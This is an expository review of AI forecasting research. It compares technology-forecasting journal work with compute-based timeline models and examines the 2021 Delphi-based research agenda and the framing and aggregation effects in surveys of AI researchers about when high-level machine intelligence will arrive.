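# Forecasting AI progress in the technology-forecasting literature: its methods, its results and how they compare with compute-based timelines

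## Two ways of studying when advanced AI will arrive

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Governments and large organisations can use these estimates to plan, and AI safety researchers can use them to decide which problems to work on first. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters usually give it as probabilities by year, for example a 10% chance by one date and 50% by a later one.

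Two groups of researchers forecast when advanced AI will arrive. The first works in technology forecasting, a field with close ties to management and planning, and publishes in journals such as *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* and *Futures*. These researchers mostly ask experts or project measured trends. The second group estimates arrival dates mainly from the computing power needed to train an advanced AI. Foundations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, fund much of this second group's work. Many effective altruists rank advanced AI among the largest risks to humanity.

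### What the forecasts are about

A forecasting target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about. A good target is specific enough for people to agree later whether it happened, such as "a program will beat the world chess champion". The most important targets in AI forecasting are much vaguer, and two of them come up often.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition comes from a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky considers that survey the best of its kind. Other surveys use the same term for a less demanding standard. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and Walsh (2017) repeated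 their question in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Two surveys can therefore give different dates for HLMI without disagreeing, because their respondents were forecasting different events.

Transformative AI is AI that has very large effects on society, whether or not it matches human minds, but authors differ on how large the effects must be. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, includes any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. Karnofsky sets a higher threshold, requiring AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", by which he means systems that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. A collection of narrow systems that upended the labour market might meet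 Gruetzemacher's definition but fall well short of Karnofsky's.

### Statistical methods, judgmental methods and scenarios

Forecasting techniques fall into two main classes, statistical and judgmental. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats scenario analysis as an auxiliary family.

A statistical method fits a model to past data and projects it forward. The simplest version is trend extrapolation. The forecaster plots an indicator, which is a measured variable whose past values can be used to project a technology's progress, and extends the line. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' favourite example is chess. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. They extended the curve and predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997, the year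 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

Chess is an unusually favorable case, though. According to Gruetzemacher, a technology indicator should measure how well the technology does its job, apply equally to whatever the technology replaces, and have a long enough record. Chess ratings meet all three criteria, since people and programs are rated on the same scale and the records go back decades. No such scale exists for progress towards HLMI.

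Where data are scarce or the system is complex, forecasters fall back on judgmental methods, which collect and combine people's opinions. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from specialists. In its cheapest form, a survey, each expert answers alone, and the main worry is that those who don't reply may have answered differently. A Delphi study is an anonymous expert survey in two or more rounds, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

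The best evidence that judgment can work comes from forecasting tournaments, in which large numbers of people predict events and organisers score them afterwards. Organisers look partly for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Superforecasters, whom researchers pick out for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, have done better than prediction markets on geopolitical questions, but Gruetzemacher notes that they do no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away. Most AI timelines run to decades. As of 2019, he also knew of no study that had measured how well the Delphi technique or its stronger rivals forecast technology in particular.

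Scenario analysis grew out of military wargames, and planners in the United States and France turned it into a civilian technique in the 1950s and 1960s. Its users describe several plausible futures and ask what they would do in each. Many regard it as a way to think about the future rather than predict it, so it fits poorly with the other two classes. A hybrid method combines statistical and judgmental forecasts, as when experts adjust the output of a fitted model. A synthesis is a document that weighs or combines several finished forecasts.

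### The academic line

The academic line begins with Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies AI forecasting, was unsure in *Michie Survey* whether he had himself run the 1972 poll on when machines would reach human-level intelligence, but archival work by Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, ties the questionnaire to him. He handed it out at a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972, with one copy for the first day and another for the last, and later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. The results appeared in *Nature* the following February, in Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Respondents split roughly evenly between expecting human-level machine intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Grace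 (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on the question for the next three decades. The journal literature starts in 2011, when Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published an expert assessment in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. More surveys followed, then a research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which the same journal published in 2021, and a 2022 paper in *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone. The literature is still small. In the agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted five academic surveys of experts since 2006 and remarked on how few broad studies of AI the field's leading journal had published.

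### Compute-based models and their funders

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. A compute-based timeline model estimates how much training compute an advanced AI would need, then forecasts the AI's arrival by projecting when that amount will become affordable. The best-known example is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It bases its estimates of the compute required partly on the human brain.

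Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, explains the appeal of this approach with the example of a pan of water being heated. Nothing is bubbling yet, but the temperature has risen from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and at 212 the water will boil. He would rather track the size and cost of AI models, which correspond to the temperature, than judge how impressive the latest systems are, because AI researchers disagree wildly about that. The analogy leaves out that the boiling point of water is known, while the amount of compute that would suffice for transformative AI is itself an estimate.

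Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the couple has given more than $4 billion through it, including to AI safety and the effective altruism community.

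The same funder also supports Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022 that gathers data on training compute and other trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million. The other donors with listed amounts gave about $2.2 million in total. These figures exclude Epoch AI's income from contract work for governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

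### People in common

The journal papers are only partly an outside check on the foundation-funded work. Most of the 15 experts whose answers shaped the 2021 agenda belonged to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI and many members in the effective altruism movement. Gruetzemacher told the forum's readers this when he announced the draft. In a short biography, *2023 Fellow Ross Gruetzemacher*, he calls himself "an effective altruist" and lists an affiliation with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

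His co-authors and helpers have similar connections. The agenda's acknowledgements include the AI Safety Research Program, which brought 20 students and junior researchers together near Oxford and Prague to work on long-term AI safety (*AISRP 2019*). The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund, gave $30,000 to David Manheim, one of the agenda's five authors, and $75,080 to Whittlestone, who co-wrote the *Futures* paper, both for other research (*August 2019*, 2019).

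The two groups also share evidence. Grace's survey, which the agenda counts as academic, was a project of AI Impacts, and Karnofsky uses it to check his own dates.

The two bodies of work differ more in venue, method and peer review than in the people involved. The agenda was published in a peer-reviewed journal and draws on a Delphi panel. Cotra circulated her report online as a draft, and it relies mainly on a calculation.

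### Forecasts with weaker ties

Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, surveyed 301 AI and robotics experts, who expected HLMI decades later than his lay respondents did. He names no funder for the survey. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had come from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad human-like ability). Walsh deliberately looked beyond those conferences because he suspected that people who work on AGI are predisposed to expect it early.

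The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, has studied AGI in several phases, including a large Delphi survey on governance. The ties here are weaker, but the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, funded the first phase together, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026).

The third case is International Futures, a free statistical model from the University of Denver that simulates 186 countries, with linked sub-models for population, energy, the economy and other systems. The university centre that houses it serves governments, international organisations and companies, and the centre's description of itself and the model mentions no effective altruist funder. Scott, Solórzano and colleagues added AI to the model in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (2017).

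They began with six areas of narrow AI: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics, reasoning and the "Internet of Things" (networked everyday devices). They scored each area out of ten for 2015, from 1 for reasoning to 3 for machine learning and computer vision. They then estimated a growth rate for each from test performance, market size and, where available, counts of academic publications. In the model, general AI arrives once reasoning reaches 5 and the other five areas reach 10. The model then switches to a "machine IQ" index, which starts at around 60 and rises towards 200 as reasoning improves.

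The central run gives a first general AI of fairly low intelligence as early as 2040, one of average human intelligence between 2046 and 2050, and superintelligence near the end of the century. Users can change the speed, and doubling it brings general AI forward to about 2030. Two runs at half speed show how much the dates depend on the other settings. Surprisingly, general AI arrives earlier in the run with the lower final level of AI in 2100, around 2051, than in the run that leaves that level unchanged, where it doesn't arrive until the 2060s.

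Scott and colleagues found their dates "generally in line" with expert surveys. This agreement is weak support for the dates, because the team had no standard dataset and set the starting scores by its own reading of the field. The central run is also inconsistent with the model's own rule. Robotics and language processing do not approach 10 until about 2050, so general AI should not be possible in 2040. The language forecast has also proved too slow. A 10 stood for near-human transcription and translation, along with complex conversation on topics for which the machine had no specific training. Chatbots were doing most of that by the mid-2020s, about 25 years earlier than the model predicted.

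## Deciding what to study: the expert-built research agenda of 2021

In 2020, researchers had little to guide them in choosing which AI forecasting questions to work on and which methods to use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no published document with an objective overview of AI forecasting, and they saw no consensus on where the field should go. They asked a panel of experts what deserved priority and built a research agenda from the answers. They posted a preprint in August 2020 and published the journal version in September 2021.

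The 2021 research agenda came from a Delphi study, although Delphi panels more often make forecasts than research plans. Colorectal surgeons, art therapists and school counsellors had already used the method to set research priorities in their own fields.

### The panel and the procedure

The team looked for people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and added two who had run workshops or scenario exercises about AI. The field was so small that they found only 32 people to invite. Fifteen took part, six after the first request and nine after a reminder. Five worked in universities, four in industry, four at nonprofits and two in government (one American and one from the European Union).

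Of the 15 participants, ten had published on AI forecasting. The other five had not, but had helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. All 17 people who did not reply had published on AI forecasting, and their median citation count was 2,088, compared with 1,195 for the ten published participants. The panel therefore overrepresented practitioners and underrepresented the most cited researchers.

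In the first round, participants answered four open questions at any length: whether forecasting AI progress is, or could be, a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritise, which methods they should use, and which important topics they were neglecting. Participants broadly agreed that the field was well defined or could become so. Many wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI research carefully and examine its outputs more closely. Participants favoured statistical modelling in about 60% of their answers on methods, judgmental techniques in 25% and hybrids of the two in 15%.

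Four facilitators then merged duplicate answers, shortened the wording and sorted the results into lists. They put the lists in a shared online document and invited the participants to discuss them anonymously. The team made this stage optional because it did not want participants to drop out. The discussion produced two minor comments.

In the second round, 12 of the 15 participants rated the importance and feasibility of each question and method from 1 to 5. Seven of them responded only after another reminder.

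Participants gave scores only once, whereas a standard Delphi study would have let them revise their scores. They saw a summary of the suggestions but never each other's scores, and they hardly discussed anything. The result is closer to a two-stage survey than to a group's considered judgement.

### The ten clusters of questions

The facilitators ended up with 39 questions in ten clusters. Nine clusters have a lead question, sometimes with narrower ones beneath it, and the tenth holds seven questions that didn't fit elsewhere. The table gives the mean scores of the lead questions. The average across all the questions was 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility.

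| Cluster | Lead question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting targets | What are the most important targets? | not scored | not scored |
| AI timelines | What are the implications of timelines? | 3.68 | 3.14 |
| Evaluating progress | How do we best evaluate overall AI progress? | 3.93 | 3.00 |
| Indicators and metrics | What are the most useful indicators? | 4.10 | 3.89 |
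| Modelling AI progress | How can we model AI progress? | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| Concrete scenarios | What are the most probable development scenarios? | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| Improving forecasting efforts | How do we produce the best forecasts? | 4.03 | 3.06 |
| Long-term forecasting | How effective can long-term forecasting be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| Dissemination | How do we use forecasts to inform decision makers? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
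| Miscellaneous | (no lead question) | – | – |

A narrower question in the long-term cluster, how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, scored highest for importance, at 4.62. Validating a forecast means finding out how far it deserves trust, for example by testing the method on historical data or comparing its early predictions with what happened. This is difficult in AI because most old forecasts were too vague to score and most of the interesting new ones are about dates still in the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered it an open question whether near-term progress can validate a long-range forecast before its date arrives.

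Using forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54) and choosing questions that matter for practical, near-term decisions (4.48) scored just below validation. The panel also wanted to know which performance metrics are relevant and effective (4.26).

Timelines, the main product of the compute-based work, did less well. Their lead question scored below average for both importance and feasibility. In their commentary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cautioned that timelines lose value when they predict something as abstract and poorly defined as HLMI. They thought surveys would be more useful for short- and medium-term forecasts. The panel still considered long-term forecasting, which the team defined as anything beyond five years, important. Its lead question scored 4.10 for importance, but its feasibility score of 2.13 was the lowest of any question.

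The panel tended to score broad questions higher than narrow ones. How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI scored 4.20, while the effect of natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) on AI's capabilities scored 3.34. The team found the low score interesting even then, because language technology was advancing so fast. The language question soon became central, as language models have since driven much of the progress that forecasters try to predict.

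The commentary does not always match the scores. In the body of the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call validation both the most important question and the most feasible. Validation did rank first for importance, but its feasibility score of 3.84, though above average, ranked only eighth among the 38 questions that the panel scored. The most feasible question was how to aggregate and report metrics, at 4.31. In the abstract of the journal version, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list validation among the highest priorities and make no claim about its feasibility.

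### How the methods scored

The panel also scored 29 methods. The table shows 11 of them, with the number of people who rated each method's importance and the standard deviation (SD) of their ratings. The SD measures how much the raters disagreed.

| Method | Importance | SD | Raters | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 0.49 | 7 | 3.67 |
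| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 1.19 | 8 | 4.17 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 0.65 | 6 | 4.40 |
| Literature review | 3.88 | 0.99 | 8 | 4.43 |
| Expert adjustment | 3.80 | 0.84 | 5 | 4.60 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 0.94 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 1.12 | 9 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 1.59 | 8 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 1.18 | 8 | 3.93 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 1.15 | 7 | 3.98 |

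Statistical techniques took five of the top nine places for importance. The only judgmental entry in the top nine was identifying clear targets, which is a step in asking experts anything. Calibration training came last of the 29 entries, and forecasting tournaments came third from last. Self-selection doesn't easily explain these low scores, because a panel with so many builders of forecasting platforms might be expected to favour markets and tournaments.

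Gruetzemacher and colleagues were not sure the panel was right about judgement. They cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose geopolitical forecasting tournaments made superforecasters famous. Tetlock had criticised expert judgement and scenario analysis in two books, but he later supported using both methods to forecast AI. They concede that this is only one expert's view. It also doesn't support using tournaments to forecast AI.

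Literature reviews appealed to the team because a newcomer can do one with few resources and learn the field along the way. Expert adjustment, in which specialists revise the output of a statistical model, scored higher on feasibility (4.60 to 4.43), so the team made another slip in calling literature reviews the most feasible method.

### How little the scores can separate

With so few raters, a gap between two averages may reflect only who happened to answer. The standard error of the gap gives a rough idea of how much it would vary from one set of similar raters to another. If different people had scored each method, the formula would be

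standard error = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters. A gap much larger than twice its standard error is hard to put down to chance.

Hybrid methods scored 4.52 for importance and tournaments scored 2.99, a difference of about 1.5 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.83²/6 + 1.18²/8), or about 0.54, so the difference is nearly three times its standard error. The panel probably thought hybrid methods were more important than tournaments.

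Hybrids' lead over extrapolation is only 0.45 points, with a standard error of √(0.83²/6 + 0.65²/6), or about 0.43, so it could easily have come from chance. Even Delphi's lead over tournaments, 0.70 points with a standard error of about 0.55, is too small to show which of the two the panel preferred.

These sums are only a rough guide, because the raters overlap. Of the twelve people who did the scoring, six scored hybrids and eight scored tournaments, so at least two must have scored both. The right calculation would use the difference between each person's two scores, which the team did not publish. The true standard error would be smaller if some raters were generous to every method, and larger if those who scored hybrids high tended to score tournaments low. The gap between hybrids and tournaments also looks more impressive than it should, because it compares the top of a list of 29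 with an entry near the bottom, and luck usually contributes to such extremes.

Raters disagreed most about prediction markets, which have a middling mean of 3.18 but the largest standard deviation in the table, 1.59. On a scale from 1 to 5, a spread that wide means that some raters thought them important and others thought they had little value.

### Missing scores and loose labels

The raters could skip items, and they skipped many. No question received more than 11 scores for importance, no method received more than nine, and three methods received only two. The team tried to correct for the gaps but judged the corrections insufficient. Nobody knows why raters left items blank. They may have skipped a method because they didn't understand it, had no opinion or were faced with a long list, and each reason would bias the averages differently.

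The lead question of the first cluster, on the most important forecasting targets, has no scores because the facilitators accidentally left it off the scoring sheet. The omission is awkward because the narrower questions beneath it scored well, and one ranked third for importance.

The preprint is also inconsistent about how many people scored hybrid methods, the winning entry. The table of scores lists six raters for importance and five for feasibility, an appendix lists five, and a footnote lists two. The appendix may be giving the feasibility count. The footnote cannot be right, because the mean and median of two scores are always equal, and hybrid methods have a mean of 4.52 and a median of 5. With five raters instead of six, the standard errors above would barely change.

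The panel's scores may partly reflect how the items were labelled. "Hybrid methods" is a whole category, while most of its rivals are single techniques. Expert adjustment, a common way to combine statistics with judgment, scored 0.7 points lower than the category when the panel rated it by name. There was a similar gap between two ideas about measurement. The panel gave 4.20 to combining test results into measures that allow comparison with humans, the third-highest score among the methods. It gave only 3.00, the joint lowest score among the questions, to a broader discipline for measuring AI, modelled on psychometrics (the measurement of human mental abilities). Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that the two ideas overlap and suspected that the wording had reduced support for the second.

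Self-selection is harder to judge. The team compared respondents with non-respondents and expected that a different sample of experts would give the same broad results. That is plausible for the general wish to see forecasts checked, but less plausible for small differences between methods, where one or two extra raters could change the ranking. The team thought the missing researchers limited what anyone could rigorously conclude, and offered the agenda as a starting point.

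### From scores to projects

Researchers can't plan a project from a score alone, so the team added projects of its own. These provide much of the agenda's practical value.

One proposal was to test whether breaking a hard forecast into parts makes it easier. A forecaster would predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, at a fixed date from two simpler quantities, the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset. Another proposal was to ask policy professionals and executives which past forecasting targets would have helped them most. The team also wanted a public repository of data on every proposed indicator of AI progress, including social indicators, so that people extrapolating trends could use the same data.

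Several projects would compare forecasting methods. Doctoral students in AI could answer questions already posted on a public forecasting website, some through a Delphi study and others through surveys and interviews, and researchers could then see which method was most accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested students because there are so few real experts that clumsy studies might tire them out and lead them to refuse to take part in later ones. The team advised researchers with no experience of eliciting expert opinion not to recruit experts.

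For validation, the experts recommended studying forecasts made five to ten years ahead, preferably by people with a good track record. If the same people also made shorter-term forecasts, researchers could learn whether accuracy over a year or two is correlated with accuracy over ten. The experts also suggested collecting about 1,000 old technology forecasts and comparing how they turned out.

They had less to offer on hybrid methods because little work existed. They pointed readers to Gruetzemacher's own 2019 framework for combining methods and to Tetlock's proposal for tournaments in which participants help write the questions as well as answer them. Nobody had yet tried either in practice.

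### What researchers took up by 2026

Much of the work that the panel and the team asked for now exists. It did not necessarily result from their recommendations, and some of it would surely have happened anyway.

Many of the examples appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review describes Epoch AI's database, which tracks computing power, hardware efficiency, electricity use and training costs. The database is close to the repository that Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted, but it lacks the social indicators. In 2023 Epoch AI also published a review of the literature on transformative AI timelines, the kind of work they had urged newcomers to do. Even the psychometric approach found support in 2025, when Dan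 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring progress towards AGI with categories from human ability testing, such as fluid reasoning and long-term memory.

Validation attracted a good deal of work, much of it tournaments and other scored forecasts. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked how well different kinds of forecaster predicted scores on AI benchmarks. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast, opened a four-month tournament on the largest risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and shows that they underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts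 of benchmark scores for that year with the results.

Tournaments thus became one of the main ways of pursuing the panel's top-ranked question, even though the panel placed them 27th out of 29 methods. The two scores need not conflict, because a rater can doubt that a tournament is the best way to predict AI, particularly decades ahead, and still want the record of right and wrong answers it produces. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments for that record. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, so they want frequent contests on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who does well.

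Some tournaments test AI programs as forecasters, so they don't measure how well anyone can predict AI progress. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran the fifth tournament in one such series. It had 173 AI programs forecast 297 questions and compared them with skilled human forecasters.

The closest match to the team's proposal for a long-running group of forecasters is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It will follow the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's eighth wave, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, combined a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 with near-term questions, including one about the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.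 Researchers can soon score the near-term answers and see whether the forecasters who did better on them hold different views about 2040, but it will take another 14 years to learn whether those views are right.

Other priorities have moved more slowly. The panel's second-ranked question was how to make forecasts useful to decision makers, and Sarma and colleagues still find that decision makers underuse them. They think this is partly because a probability alone doesn't show an official what difference a policy would make. They also find that researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential compute-based models, check them for coding errors or test them under other assumptions. Their list of unsolved problems includes how much weight to give a forecaster's long-range predictions on the basis of a good short-range record.

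## Choosing what to forecast and surveying AI researchers

A forecaster has to choose a target before choosing a method, and in AI the choice of target can change the forecast by decades. Most surveys have asked about HLMI, AGI or similar targets, which compare machines with people. Such targets suit AI researchers but are less useful to a government that wants to know how much society will change.

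### Levels of transformative AI

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so forecasting it requires a threshold for how large those effects must be. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019, published in *Futures* in 2022), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition from Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, required radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Another covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range.

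Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone built their own version from the history of technology. In their scheme, a change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would cripple hospitals and trade and very likely kill a great many people. They then grade irreversible changes by breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are for their time), which gives three levels.

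| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons' effect on war | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, probably with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
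| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to bend long-run measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that had looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

The levels in the table help clarify arguments, because two people might both call AI transformative even though one expects it to matter as much as electricity and the other as much as the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think that many separate AI services could together cause radical change, even if none of them had human-level intelligence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of a strategy game about AI, uses the top level, "radically transformative AI", for the most advanced technology that players can reach.

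The levels work less well as targets for dated forecasts. They depend on a technology's potential to change society, and people could argue for years about whether a given system had that potential. Waiting for the effects is no simpler, because technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after long improvement and many complementary inventions. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the date is for the technology or for its effects, which could come decades apart.

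The threshold has also shifted within Gruetzemacher's work. In a survey paper from the same year, he and two colleagues called AI transformative if it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. In the three-level scheme, AI that can do most economically relevant tasks is the likely way to reach the radical level.

### Every task or every job

Surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of delayed effects by asking what machines could do. In the AI Impacts series, the instructions for the main questions end with "Think feasibility, not adoption." This defines the forecasting target more clearly, but the answers still depend heavily on how the question describes that target.

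In the 2016 survey, researchers forecast both HLMI, when machines could outperform people at every task, and the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation or be very close to it. But the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, and full automation reached 50% only after about 120 years.

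The gap persisted in two more rounds of the survey, in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports both rounds and compares them with the 2016 survey.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers taking part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
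| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, so differences between the two groups can't explain a gap that large. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation also came after respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of an occupation that would be among the last.

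That last step could plausibly explain much of the gap. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". The most common suggestions for the last occupation were in computing and mathematics, the category that includes AI research. If this explanation is right, the later date reflects more thought about hard cases, though it may also reflect respondents' belief that their own work is unusually difficult.

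Other writers also mix up the definitions when they report the results. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as evidence of framing effects, but they mistakenly give HLMI Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition.

Even careful researchers have changed the wording between surveys. For *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, but asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The "almost" makes it harder to track opinion over time, since the last few tasks may take the longest. AI Impacts reused nearly all of the 2016 questions in its next survey (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

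The wording stayed the same, so it doesn't explain the drop between the last two columns of the table. The even-odds date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The drop was statistically significant among the respondents for whom Grace and colleagues tested it. The 2023 wave added four publication venues, but researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues don't explain the change.

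The 2047 date is now three years old, and researchers' opinions, which changed quickly before, may well have changed again. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when its *FAQ* on the survey's methods appeared in October 2025.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents in the 2023 wave estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way.

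Respondents who filled in years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a difference in the same direction. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups, so it depends partly on the decision to split respondents in half.

The unprocessed answers show the effect of question wording more directly. In a reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the median respondent asked for years gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. The median respondent asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. For full automation, respondents asked for years gave 70 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

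Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. One possible reason for the difference is that people asked to fill in a number of years are more likely to assume the event will happen and just pick a date, whereas people asked to fill in a probability can answer zero.

### Turning three answers into one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, so the researchers need a way to fill in the rest of the curve and combine thousands of curves into one. Let F(t) be the probability that a respondent gives to the milestone arriving within t years. Grace and colleagues assume that F follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the timescale. Adamczewski describes how they fitted it. For each person, they chose the two numbers that make

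(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the person's probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the matching numbers of years. They then averaged everyone's curves,

average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. By the method's measure this is a small error, about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it turns a real doubt into near certainty. Surprisingly, the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

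Averaging matters much more. Suppose five people give full automation a 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 100% chance by a certain year. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%, and neither describes the group well. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. The mean probability in such a group rises slowly as the forecast year gets later, because the people who think the event is centuries away keep it low. In his reconstruction of the published method, the forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

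Adamczewski prefers the median, although he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting only the 20% and 80% dates.

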